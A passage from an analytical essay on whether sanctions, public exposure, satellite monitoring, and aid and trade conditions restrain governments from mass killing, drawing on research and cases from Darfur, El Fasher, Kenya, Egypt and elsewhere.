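Sanctions can cause great harm even when they do not change what a government does. Wood estimated that each step up in the severity of UN economic sanctions reduced the target's national output by about 2.3 per cent. For US sanctions the figure was about 0.4 per cent, perhaps because the target could still trade with other countries. Gutmann and colleagues cite research by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found that highly effective sanctions could damage public health as much as a major war. Gutmann's team later estimated that US sanctions reduced life expectancy at birth by almost half a year.

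Estimates for individual countries can be unreliable. The Holocaust Museum's earlier review repeats a 1995 report that as many as 576,000 Iraqi children had died under the UN embargo. Household surveys after 2003 did not show a rise in child deaths on that scale. But the embargo did contribute to a humanitarian crisis with widespread malnutrition, while Saddam Hussein enriched himself by evading it.

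Rulers can often decide whom sanctions hurt. Rhodesia's white minority government shifted much of the burden onto the black population, and in Haiti some wealthy people profited while much of the country went hungry. The people who suffer most are therefore often those whose support the ruler needs least. If he wants to destroy or drive out part of the population, their hunger may even help him do so.

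### Freezing a ruler's money

Sanctions can also target the money that pays for the killing. In *Using Economic Sanctions to Prevent Mass Atrocities*, Lopez and Geaghan-Breiner (2022) recommend freezing the assets of a regime's leaders, security commanders and financial backers as soon as signs of mass killing appear. They argue that sanctions usually come too late and do too little, and that the few partial successes combined quick, targeted measures with other forms of pressure. They count Bosnia, Darfur, Syria and Myanmar among the failures, and blame those in Syria and Myanmar partly on allies who helped the regimes evade sanctions.

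In 2011, foreign governments froze about $36 billion in Libyan assets in a week. Lopez and Geaghan-Breiner believe that this kept Muammar Gaddafi from hiring mercenaries and buying more weapons. The freeze was a clear use of direct leverage, but foreign air forces began bombing his troops within weeks, so it is hard to say how many lives the freeze saved.

They also credit sanctions and UN peacekeepers with preventing mass atrocities in Côte d'Ivoire in 2011, after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept that he had lost an election. But about 3,000 people died in the violence after the vote. Less than two weeks after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Gbagbo, his rival's forces captured him, following French and UN helicopter attacks on his heavy weapons. The sanctions may have weakened him, but they did not make him step down.

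## Does exposing killings restrain the governments behind them?

Naming and shaming means publicising abuses and condemning those responsible. Unlike sanctions, it takes no money or goods from anyone, so it restrains a ruler only if he fears what people will think or do once they know about the killing. It is cheap enough for a newspaper or a campaign group to try. The evidence that it slows mass killing is somewhat better than the evidence that sanctions do.

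### What happens after condemnation

Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012) examined ongoing genocides and politicides from 1976 to 2008, the same period in which he later found that sanctions had no effect. The most extreme killing became less severe after criticism from Amnesty International, Northern news media and the UN Commission on Human Rights. Krain argues that perpetrators reduce the killing to divert attention, protect their standing at home and abroad, and relieve pressure from other governments.

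DeMeritt (2012), in *International Organizations and Government Killing*, studied only governments' deliberate killing of civilians. Criticism from human rights organisations and the UN made such killing less likely and, where it happened, less severe. She also tested the news media but does not credit them with the same effect. Publicity did more to prevent killing from starting than to limit deaths afterwards. Krain studied only cases where the killing had already begun, so he could not have detected this preventive effect.

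Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman (2020) reached a narrower conclusion. According to Peace Science Digest, they followed mass atrocities from 1975 to 2008 and counted Amnesty's reports and press releases on each country. Publicity was associated with less severe killing in politicides, but not in killing based on ethnic identity. In a hypothetical politicide, the chance of the killing becoming less severe was 63 per cent if Amnesty published nothing and 66.5 per cent if it published one report, or one extra improvement in about 29 cases. The difference between the two types of killing fits the researchers' expectation that politicides leave more room for compromise, but they could not test that explanation.

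*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008), which compares 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, has the least encouraging results. Political terror, which covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, usually continued after a country was criticised and sometimes increased, while political rights such as fair elections sometimes improved. Hafner-Burton measured criticism by counting how many of three sources criticised a country each year: Amnesty, the magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist* (counted together), and the UN Commission on Human Rights.

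The increases in terror were small. With each additional source of criticism, torture rose by 0.047 points the following year on a scale from 0 to 2, so criticism from all three sources would be associated with a rise of about 0.14. Disappearances rose by less. Killing did not change by a statistically significant amount in the main analysis. It rose in an alternative model, but the rise fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hafner-Burton looked up to ten years ahead and never found a clear fall in terror.

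She suggests that some leaders can pass an election law but cannot control their police and prison guards. Others give in to foreign demands for elections and then use violence to make sure they win. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe's men beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted his supporters until he withdrew from the election.

### Why the studies disagree

As with sanctions, the researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. If a government killed fewer people but tortured more, DeMeritt would count that as an improvement, while Hafner-Burton might count it as a decline. Hafner-Burton also studied many countries where the police abused prisoners but the government never attempted a massacre.

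Timing could make publicity look more effective than it was. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people in the first year of a campaign, 20,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third, by which time most of the survivors have fled. Amnesty would probably publish most in the second year, and deaths would fall by 80 per cent in the third even if its reports had no effect. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* gives some reason to worry about this. It concludes that before the 1990s mass killing mostly ended when the perpetrators had achieved their aims by force. Endings varied more after that, but national politics still mattered more than international policy.

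Better reporting can also make torture appear to increase when it has not. Hafner-Burton's terror scores come from the US State Department's yearly reports, so they could rise if Amnesty's work led diplomats to discover prisons they had missed. This may account for some of the increase she found.

The selection effect is also less straightforward for publicity than for sanctions, because critics do not concentrate on the worst governments. In 2000, eleven countries received the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. North Korea received far less publicity than its record deserved. Hafner-Burton cites research by James Ron and others showing that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those whose abuses involved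 Western governments, for instance through military aid.

She tried to correct for these choices with the kind of method Gutmann's team used for sanctions. In the test for terror, she predicted criticism from the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. She still estimated more terror after criticism, but the result was far from statistically significant. These variables predicted criticism only weakly, as she acknowledges, and a large army might also make repression easier. Her evidence therefore gives little reason to believe that publicity causes terror, but it also counts against the idea that publicity generally stops it.

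The favourable studies support one another less than independent studies would, because Krain's study and the one by Broache and Cronin-Furman cover nearly the same years and both use Amnesty's publications. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 reports, only 2 of which deal with mass atrocities, and describes the findings as mixed. An earlier edition, *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, found moderate evidence that criticism works better when it comes from a body made up of governments, such as the UN.

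### Criticism from friends and from rivals

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in Public Seminar that governments mostly criticise the countries they have least influence over. She draws on data from many countries, survey experiments and a detailed study of Iran. A government takes criticism from an ally more seriously, because it wants to keep the relationship and cannot easily dismiss the charge as enemy propaganda. But the ally also has something to lose by speaking out. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Saudi Arabia threatened to retaliate economically against American criticism. Criticising a rival is much less risky and may even be popular at home.

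Rulers can benefit from defying such criticism. In UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, Terman says that foreign condemnation makes the public more nationalist and more hostile to human rights campaigners, so leaders gain support by defying it and lose support by giving in. Her example is a Ugandan bill against homosexuality, first proposed in 2009, which in some versions included the death penalty. After Western governments condemned the bill and some suspended aid, Ugandan politicians championed it as a defence of national independence. President Yoweri Museveni, who Terman believes wanted a milder outcome, was left with little room to seek one.

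*Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder 2019) explains this reaction through the psychology of groups. People take much of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and they may hear condemnation of their government as contempt for themselves. Religious leaders and politicians can use the resulting anger to build a mass movement against the reform. Uhuru Kenyatta, whom the International Criminal Court had charged with crimes against humanity, won Kenya's presidency in 2013 on a platform that attacked the court as imperialist.

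Snyder read the ten most recent reports by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in March 2019 and judged that the abuses in all ten reflected attitudes common among the public. He thinks shaming is least likely to backfire when it comes from inside the group, concerns a particular act that people can change, and puts pressure on the perpetrators' associates as well as the perpetrators. A demand to stop burning villages meets the second condition better than a demand to change family law. But it could still provoke a backlash where much of the public supports the army and hates its victims, as in Myanmar during the expulsion of the Rohingya.

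Terman's comparison has its own selection problem. Allies may criticize a government mainly when they think it is ready to listen, and they may also privately threaten to withhold weapons or money. Their criticism could then work because of the threat rather than the shame. For a ruler who does not need his people, the threat would matter more than the shame, since an ally's weapons and money give it direct leverage over him.

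### Whose reaction matters

Publicity can affect a ruler in several ways, and some of them do not require him to care what his own people think.

| What might follow exposure | Who has to act | Does it depend on people he needs at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters desert him | Officials, officers or voters | Yes |
| Those ordered to kill refuse, fearing blame | Soldiers and militiamen | Yes |
| He loses foreign money, goods or arms | Foreign governments, banks and buyers | No |
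| He risks arrest abroad or armed attack | Foreign courts and armies | No |
| Intended victims escape in time | The victims and those who warn or shelter them | No |

DeMeritt's theory concerns the second row. She treats killing as a task that a government delegates to individuals, so outsiders can discourage it by influencing either the government or the individuals. The two can come into conflict, as they did in Guinea. On 28 September 2009 its security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest in a stadium in Conakry. US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and others condemned the massacre, the International Criminal Court began looking into it, and an American official told the military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, that he was responsible. In December the commander of Camara's guard shot and wounded him, and later said Camara had tried to make him take all the blame. Camara went abroad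 for treatment, and Guinea held elections the next year.

Sanctions by the European Union and African organisations also put pressure on Camara, so the pressure did not come from publicity alone. But he was in danger largely because foreigners had given people a reason to avoid blame for the massacre, and because he depended on an armed man who wanted to avoid that blame. A ruler who used machines to do the killing would not face this danger, unless the engineers who maintained them feared prosecution. He would also gain less from a nationalist backlash, since he would not need the popularity it brought him.

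The other routes in the table depend on foreigners. In the earlier formula, exposure mainly raises p, the chance that outside pressure comes. It does not increase the money or arms that foreigners can withhold. With the invented numbers used with that formula, even pressure that was sure to come did not deter a ruler who could do without his people.

A warning can help victims even if the ruler's behaviour does not change, but only if they have a way out and somewhere to go.

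### Finding evidence from a distance

Governments used to be able to hide massacres by keeping journalists and aid workers away. Satellites have made this harder. The simplest way to detect destruction by satellite is to compare images of the same place from different dates. Amnesty International published a 2004 image of Donkey Dereis, a village in south Darfur, with hundreds of huts standing. An image from two years later showed vegetation growing over the site, and analysts counted 1,171 missing homes.

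More frequent images narrow down the date of an attack. After reports that attackers had burned the villages of Negeha and Jaghara in South Darfur in December 2010, Amnesty International and the American Association for the Advancement of Science compared images from December 2005, January 2010 and December 2010. They identified 819 damaged structures. The January image allowed them to rule out damage from the previous four years.

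Burning also leaves traces in light that the human eye cannot see. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light (NIR) and less short-wave infrared (SWIR), while burned ground tends to do the opposite. Analysts often combine the two in an index called the normalised burn ratio:

**NBR = (NIR − SWIR) / (NIR + SWIR)**

If a patch of land reflects 30 per cent of near-infrared and 20 per cent of short-wave infrared light before a fire, its score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If it reflects 15 and 25 per cent afterwards, the score falls to −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25. A sudden drop of this size suggests burning, but farmers burn fields too, so analysts also check whether the burned area matches the location of a village.

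A researcher named Marx used changes in reflected light to date the burning of villages in Darfur from 2002 to 2008 (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). His images came from Landsat, a series of American satellites that cover much larger areas than commercial ones, but in less detail. People already knew roughly which year most villages had burned. Marx could sometimes narrow the date to a two-week window, so the attacks could be compared with troop movements or peace talks.

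*On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020) describes how two other instruments detected destruction during the 2017 campaign against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Heat sensors on NASA satellites picked up fires as they burned. Radar, which works through cloud and at night, showed where villages had been razed and new buildings later put up. The new buildings suggest that the authorities did not expect the inhabitants to return.

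Artificial intelligence can search far more images than human analysts can. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Comparing the numbers for the same place on two dates can reveal a change without anyone first labelling thousands of examples of fire damage. Other researchers have trained software to count vehicles as a sign of where people have gone. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) presents a dataset of more than 100,000 labelled vehicles in images of 54 Middle Eastern cities. Early results from the Syrian civil war roughly matched other records of displacement, though vehicle counts miss the many people who flee on foot.

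Satellite images rarely show who set a fire or whether anyone was inside the house. Photographs and videos can help, once investigators have checked them. They first search for older copies, because people often repost footage from other wars. They geolocate a video, or work out where it was filmed, by comparing minarets, road junctions or the outline of hills with satellite images and other photographs. The length and direction of shadows can then indicate the time of day. A second video from another angle makes a mistake or a forgery less likely. Uniforms, vehicles and accents may identify the unit.

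*Sudan* (Heck, Davies and colleagues, 2013) compared images covering more than 40,000 square kilometres with over 2,000 published reports of incidents between January 2011 and mid-2012. It found signs that attackers had deliberately destroyed more than 2,000 homes and other civilian structures and had targeted four humanitarian facilities.

A communications blackout stops videos and witness reports from getting out, but it doesn't stop satellites from taking pictures. Satellite images can show burned villages, and researchers used them to locate the detention camps in Xinjiang. They may show little, however, when an army shoots people in the streets and quickly removes the bodies. A blackout is therefore especially useful against urban protesters, as in Iran in January 2026.

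### Watching Darfur and South Kordofan

In 2007 Amnesty tried to use satellites to prevent attacks instead of only recording them. Its Eyes on Darfur project publicly monitored 12 villages that attackers had not yet destroyed. WBFO's *Sudan's At-Risk Villages Get Help from Satellites* (2007) reported that Amnesty chose villages that were near resources such as water or had received threats. Amnesty hoped that people around the world would look at the images and press Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, to admit peacekeepers. Commanders would also know that outsiders could see what their men did.

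Amnesty International's *Darfur* (2009) reported that by late 2009 attackers had struck several of these villages and at least partly destroyed them. Amnesty had also identified the Negeha region as at risk before its villages burned in 2010. Scott Edwards, Amnesty's US advocacy director for Africa, said in an Amnesty statement that the destruction of Negeha showed what happened when attention faded. Foreign governments were then focused on South Sudan's coming independence referendum.

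Amnesty had picked villages that were already in unusual danger, so these attacks do not prove that the monitoring was useless. In *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, a research project that began in 2015, Gordon set out to assess whether the satellite project in Darfur had reduced violence. A fair test has to account for how the villages were chosen and check whether the attackers simply moved to places nobody was watching.

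The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney helped found in 2010, tried to issue warnings quickly enough for governments to act. It bought or received recent high-resolution satellite images and compared them with reports from people on the ground. Raymond (2013), who had worked on the project, explains that it turned to satellites partly because observers were losing access. The UN peacekeepers in the border areas of Abyei and South Kordofan could operate only until July 2011, and the Sudanese government heavily restricted aid groups.

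The project collected a great deal of evidence despite what The Daily Beast's *Clooney’s Satellites Detect Sudan Threat* calls the government's information blackout. It documented the burning of at least 292 square miles of farms and grassland and the destruction of 26 villages in South Kordofan and 16 in Blue Nile, another border state. It also issued at least one accurate warning of an attack. Kumar, an analyst of Sudanese politics, wrote that the project noticed threatening troop movements in South Kordofan shortly before the government launched an offensive on several fronts. The warning did not stop the offensive, and she blamed foreign policymakers' lack of commitment.

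The killings in Darfur were well known by 2006, and the US government had called them genocide in 2004. Still, a lack of evidence once seemed a plausible explanation for foreign inaction. A former aid worker who arrived in 2006 recalls in Foreign Policy's *Satellite Surveillance Can Trace Atrocities but Not Stop Them* (2020) that the Sudanese government denied involvement and that satellite proof would have seemed the perfect solution. Foreigners eventually responded with sanctions, peacekeepers and an international arrest warrant for Bashir, but he stayed in power until 2019.

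### El Fasher, from warning to massacre

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias Bashir had used in Darfur, went to war with Sudan's army in April 2023. Its killings after that date fit the definition of state killing only loosely, because the recognised government did not commit them. They are still useful evidence on whether exposure restrains killing, because outsiders had watched the RSF closely before it captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

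According to the Sudan Conflict Observatory, a massacre in El Geneina, in western Darfur, had killed more than a thousand civilians by June 2023. In July, The World's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* (2023) reported that Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab was working with the US State Department to document abuses. The lab, led by Nathaniel Raymond, a veteran of Satellite Sentinel, combined satellite images with information from the ground to predict attacks.

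The RSF besieged El Fasher in the spring of 2024. In April the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, publicly warned that a large-scale massacre was possible there, and in June the Security Council demanded an end to the siege. The United States declared in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide elsewhere in Darfur. That April, RSF fighters overran Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people just outside El Fasher, and killed hundreds.

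In August 2025 the Yale lab reported, from a series of satellite images, that the RSF was building earth walls around the city and had put up about 31 kilometres of them. Walls like these keep food out and make it hard for people to leave, so they were a clear sign of what might happen if the defences failed. The RSF captured the army's main base on 26 October.

Within days the lab had found objects the size of human bodies in new satellite images, along with reddish stains on ground that had been clear. RSF fighters also filmed themselves shooting unarmed people and posted the videos, which suggests that they did not much fear exposure. A communications blackout made it hard to reach survivors inside the city, but people who escaped described mass killing. In later images, many of the objects were gone and the earth nearby was disturbed, which is consistent with burial. Thousands of people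 probably died, though satellite images cannot provide a reliable count.

Most of the new foreign penalties came after the city fell. The UN Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry in November, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on RSF commanders. The RSF announced the arrest of one fighter notorious for his videos. The arrest suggests that its leaders cared somewhat about their image abroad, but it required little sacrifice from them. No foreign army had come to protect the city, and the United Arab Emirates, which denies many investigators' accusations that it arms the RSF, had faced no serious penalty.

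Governments knew the city was in danger. They had 18 months of warnings, a recent massacre by the same force and images of the walls going up. They did not know exactly when the city would fall, and some may have hoped that negotiations would prevent an assault. But they were unwilling to risk sending troops or to start a serious quarrel with a rich ally.

The threat of prosecution did not stop the killing either. On 6 October 2025, less than three weeks before El Fasher fell, the International Criminal Court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a former militia leader, of atrocities he had committed in Darfur more than twenty years earlier. It was the court's first conviction for crimes there.

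## Does dependence on Western aid and trade restrain autocrats?

Many autocrats rely on Western governments for aid and on Western customers for export income. This gives outsiders direct leverage, because they can withdraw either one even if no one rises up at home. Western donors attached political conditions to aid more often after the Cold War, and some trade agreements let members suspend benefits over human rights abuses. These conditions have a better record of producing elections than of stopping governments from killing people.

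### Elections without restraint

In *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way divide Western influence into leverage and linkage. Leverage is a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, such as a threat to its aid. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and Western-led institutions. These ties include trade, but also people who have studied abroad, foreign-funded campaign groups and politicians with allies in foreign parties. Levitsky and Way argue that both leverage and linkage made authoritarian rule harder to sustain after the Cold War, but that leverage without linkage rarely produced democracy.

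A ruler who fears losing aid can hold an election, which donors can easily observe, and still use the police and courts against his opponents. When a country has many ties to the West, more outsiders notice these subtler abuses, and more people in the country would lose something if it became isolated.

Kenya, one of the countries Levitsky and Way studied in their wider research, depended heavily on aid but had few other ties to the West. In November 1991 donors suspended new aid, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. Politicians close to him then organised attacks on ethnic groups they expected to vote against him. The violence killed about 1,500 people between 1991 and 1993. Moi won the 1992 election against a divided opposition, and donors resumed aid the following year.

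Slovakia had much closer ties to Western Europe. In December 1997 the EU left it out of the first group of former communist countries invited to begin membership talks, largely because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's treatment of his opponents. Most Slovaks wanted to join. Civic groups with foreign funding encouraged people to vote, and opposition parties formed a government after the 1998 election. Slovakia joined the EU in 2004.

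Mečiar had never organised violence like Kenya's, so the comparison is better evidence of how outside pressure affects democracy than of how it affects killing. He also lost power because he needed votes. Linkage works mostly through voters, businesspeople and officials at home, so much of it is indirect leverage. A ruler who did not need these people could ignore most of its effects, although his family's property abroad might still give outsiders some hold over him.

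An autocrat could also cut his country's ties with the West himself. *External Influence and Democratization* (2014), which examines Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, criticises Levitsky and Way for overlooking the domestic elites who can strengthen or weaken links with foreign powers. Rulers who plan to repress their people have the most reason to weaken links with the West. Linkage may therefore look more effective than it is, because some of the countries with these links are those whose rulers expected little trouble from them.

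### Aid conditions after the Cold War

Western threats to withdraw aid were hard to believe while donors needed allies against the Soviet Union. An African ruler could also look for another patron, as Somalia's Siad Barre did when he turned from Moscow to Washington in the late 1970s. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) argues that the Soviet collapse made Western conditions on aid credible. A study of sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 had found a small positive relationship between aid and democracy. Dunning reanalysed it and found that the relationship held only after the Cold War.

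The timing fits his explanation, but African governments also faced debt crises and large protests around 1990, which could have forced them to hold elections even without donor demands. The study measured democracy rather than killing.

Donors continued to protect some allies after the Cold War. Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, but that autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change afterwards.

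Ethiopia was one ally that donors were reluctant to punish. Its security forces killed 193 civilians during protests over the 2005 election, according to an official inquiry. Donors stopped paying directly into the central budget but redirected much of the money to a programme for local services, and total aid soon rose. They did not want to take schools and clinics away from poor Ethiopians, and the United States valued the government's help against Islamist militants in neighbouring Somalia.

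### A natural experiment with EU aid

Simple comparisons of aid and human rights can mislead because donors may give more to countries that already have better records, as Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* explains. *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov, 2017) avoids this problem by using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which passes to a different member state every six months. The state that holds it from July to December can influence the aid budget, and the order of rotation is unrelated to how former colonies are treating their people that year.

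When a former colonial power holds the EU presidency, its former colonies receive extra EU aid the next year. The researchers averaged these countries' rights and democracy scores over the four years after the aid year. They studied aid from 20 of these presidencies, from 1986 to 2005. Rights and democracy improved, but the gains did not last long after the extra aid ended.

The extra aid was modest. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, a preliminary re-analysis, reproduces an increase of 0.15 in the natural logarithm of aid, or about 16 per cent. With controls for factors such as income and oil revenue, the increase was about 13 per cent. To estimate what aid itself does, the method divides the change in rights by the change in aid:

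**effect of aid = change in rights score / change in log aid**

Suppose the rights score rose by 0.3 points after a former colonial power's presidency, while log aid rose by 0.15. The estimated effect would be 0.3 / 0.15 = 2 points for each one-unit rise in log aid (multiplying aid by about 2.7). Because the denominator is so small, small errors in it can change the estimate a great deal. In Iannantuoni's figures, the rise in aid was about two and a half times its standard error without controls and about twice with them. Statisticians usually want a ratio above three before relying on this method.

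As a check, Iannantuoni looked at presidencies from January to June, which have little influence over the budget, and found that they brought former colonies no significant extra aid. This supports the study's basic design. But when she examined 109 former colonies one by one, without controls, about 45 per cent appeared to receive less aid after their former ruler's presidency. The average effect may therefore not apply to most recipients.

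The experiment gives no clear evidence that aid reduces state killing. The researchers' rights index, which runs from 0 to 14, covers freedoms such as speech, movement, religion and voting, but not killing or torture. Iannantuoni confirmed the improvement on that index but found no significant improvement on a measure by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which draws on evidence of killings, torture and disappearances. She found no significant effect on democracy either. The experiment also tested extra aid, and a ruler might respond differently to the threat of a cut.

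Aid may even make a ruler less dependent on the people by replacing taxes, much as oil revenue does. *Aid and Political Violence* (Pan and Schneider, 2025) suggests that aid may also lead politicians in fragile democracies to use targeted violence to win office, because it gives local governments money to spend as they choose and so gives politicians more to gain from office.

But suddenly withdrawing aid can also do harm. *Costly Signals?*, which covers 1981 to 2013, links sharp cuts in democracy aid to more repression. It argues that such cuts weaken civic groups and suggest to rulers that donors no longer care what they do. Some donors may have withdrawn because they saw a crackdown coming, which would make the cuts look more harmful than they were. Even in 2026, *Foreign Aid for Human Rights*, a study of 121 recipient countries, described aid's influence on human rights as largely unknown.

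### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements can make market access depend on respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton, in *Trading Human Rights* (2005), distinguishes hard standards, which tie trade benefits to specific human rights principles, from soft standards, which members can ignore without losing anything. The EU's association agreements with Mediterranean countries had hard standards, while the West African Economic and Monetary Union had soft ones. She also includes one-way schemes in which rich countries lower tariffs for poor ones.

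Her explanation rests on the difference between persuasion and coercion. Most human rights treaties rely on persuading governments to change their beliefs, which takes time and rarely works on rulers who benefit from repression. A hard trade clause only has to make rulers lose more from repression than they gain. Sometimes a threat may be enough, because giving in early spares both sides the cost of sanctions.

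Hafner-Burton tested this on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. She concluded that trade agreements with hard standards often reduced repression, but that agreements with soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties did not systematically do so. Her evidence concerns repression in general, so it does not show that trade clauses prevent massacres.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, question the result because governments choose which agreements to join. A government that expects to torture its opponents has good reason to avoid an agreement that would punish it for that. If mostly well-behaved governments sign, their good behaviour afterwards does not show that the clause changed anything. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in sanctions research.

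Individual cases are also hard to interpret. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* describes how Mauritania set up a commissariat whose tasks included addressing slavery. In 1999 US President Bill Clinton said he intended to grant it trade preferences. Mauritania's improved human rights record played a part, but its government had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq.

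Cambodia shows that a penalty can fail even when a donor imposes it. After Cambodia's government dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, the EU responded in August 2020 by ending tariff preferences on about a fifth of the country's exports to Europe, worth roughly €1 billion a year. The government did not restore the party, and in 2023 it held another election without serious competition. Many garment workers depended on European orders, but the ruling party relied more on its control of the security forces and could count on Chinese support.

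### Trade openness and genocide

Research on genocide suggests that trade might matter even without a human rights clause. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them. Low trade openness was one of six factors that together distinguished these 35 from the rest with 74 per cent accuracy. The other five were the scale of the upheaval, earlier genocides, an exclusionary ideology, autocratic rule and a ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority.

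Trade openness is usually defined as exports plus imports, divided by national income. It measures how much a country trades relative to its income, but not how much of that trade outsiders would be willing to stop.

| Country | Trade as share of national income | Share of trade with governments that would cut it off | Trade at risk, as share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
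| B | 40% | 60% | 24% |

Country A is more open than Country B, but its ruler has less to fear from losing trade. If the threat of losing trade prevents genocide, genocide should be less likely in B, other things being equal. If open economies are safer for some other reason, it should be less likely in A. Researchers cannot use total trade to tell which explanation is right.

Open economies share other traits that might reduce killing. Their leaders may be more used to following legal rules, and their businesses may have more to lose from disorder of any kind. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since the upheaval that leads to mass killing also drives away traders. Foreign governments may already have restricted trade with a country because its government was dangerous.

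Oil exporters also trade heavily, yet Esteban and colleagues linked oil to more mass killing. Low openness to trade is therefore a useful warning sign, but that does not show that threatening a country's trade would restrain its ruler.

### When donors demand economic reform

Foreign governments and lenders often use a ruler's dependence to demand lower spending, fewer subsidies or faster privatisation. The conditions that made political demands credible in Africa also gave donors great influence over economic policy. Mkandawire (2010) describes how falling export prices, debt and the loss of private lenders left many governments pleading for aid, and how they could no longer play donors off against one another once the Cold War ended. He argues that outside economic demands restricted governments' choices and produced "democracy deficits", in which citizens could vote out a president but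 his successor would have to follow much the same policy.

Such demands can lead to killing when they cause hardship and the government shoots protesters. In January 1977 Egypt cut food subsidies under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Riots followed, the army moved in, and about 80 people died before the government restored the subsidies. In 2024 Kenya's government proposed tax increases while trying to meet revenue targets in an IMF programme, and police killed dozens of people during the protests that followed.

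A lender that judges a government mainly by its budget gives it little reason to avoid violence, and may reward a ruler who can enforce unpopular cuts. The lenders did not order either government to shoot, however, and both governments had serious financial problems that might have forced them to raise taxes or cut spending even without a loan, perhaps more abruptly.

### Other lenders and less willing donors

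A threat to withdraw aid weakens if the ruler can replace the money or doubts that the donor will act. If he receives aid worth 2 units to him and thinks there is an even chance that donors will withdraw it, his expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If another lender would replace half the money and he puts the chance of withdrawal at 0.2, his expected loss falls to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, a fifth of what it was.

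Gulf governments offered Egypt an alternative to Western aid in 2013. After the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in July, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised $12 billion, about eight times what the United States gave Egypt in a year. On 14 August, security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square. Saudi Arabia said Arab countries would make up for any Western aid cuts. The United States withheld some aid in October, including weapons, but later restored most of it.

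China has also given governments an alternative to Western aid. It rarely makes loans depend on elections or human rights, though it expects diplomatic support, especially over Taiwan. But its lending to African governments fell sharply after peaking at nearly $30 billion in 2016, and governments must repay loans but not grants. Chinese finance has therefore made Western conditions less effective without fully replacing Western aid.

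The largest recent change in donors' willingness came from the United States. Ahmed (2016) noted that the State Department called promoting human rights a central goal of American foreign aid. In January 2025 President Donald Trump paused aid for a review, saying that much of it did not serve American interests or values. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US Agency for International Development was cancelling 83 per cent of its programmes, and in July the State Department took over the rest. Rubio said the agency had achieved too little for its cost and that he would favour countries willing to help themselves. Critics warned that the cuts would cause many deaths from disease and hunger and leave local human rights groups without support. Britain also announced that it would cut its aid budget to pay for defence.

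Once a donor has ended aid for reasons unrelated to a ruler's conduct, it can no longer threaten to take that money away. It could offer to restore the aid in return for better behaviour, but that would work only if the ruler believed the offer.

Washington also became less willing to criticise other governments. In July 2025 the State Department, citing respect for national sovereignty, told diplomats to avoid judging the fairness of foreign elections unless doing so served a clear American interest.

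The United States also imposed sanctions on people who investigate abuses. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He said in the order that the court had no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel, since neither had joined it, and that its actions endangered American personnel. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes in the Palestinian territories because Palestine is a member. The administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and later several judges. Seventy-nine member countries said such measures increased the risk of impunity for the most serious crimes.

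In July the administration sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Rubio accused her of antisemitism and of encouraging the court to prosecute Americans and Israelis. Albanese rejected the accusations, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the United States to lift the sanctions.

The administration still threatened to cut aid when it objected to particular killings. In November 2025 Trump threatened to end all aid to Nigeria, accusing its government of allowing Islamist militants to kill Christians. Nigeria denied this and said the militants killed Muslims as well.

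## Can arms suppliers make a client government stop?

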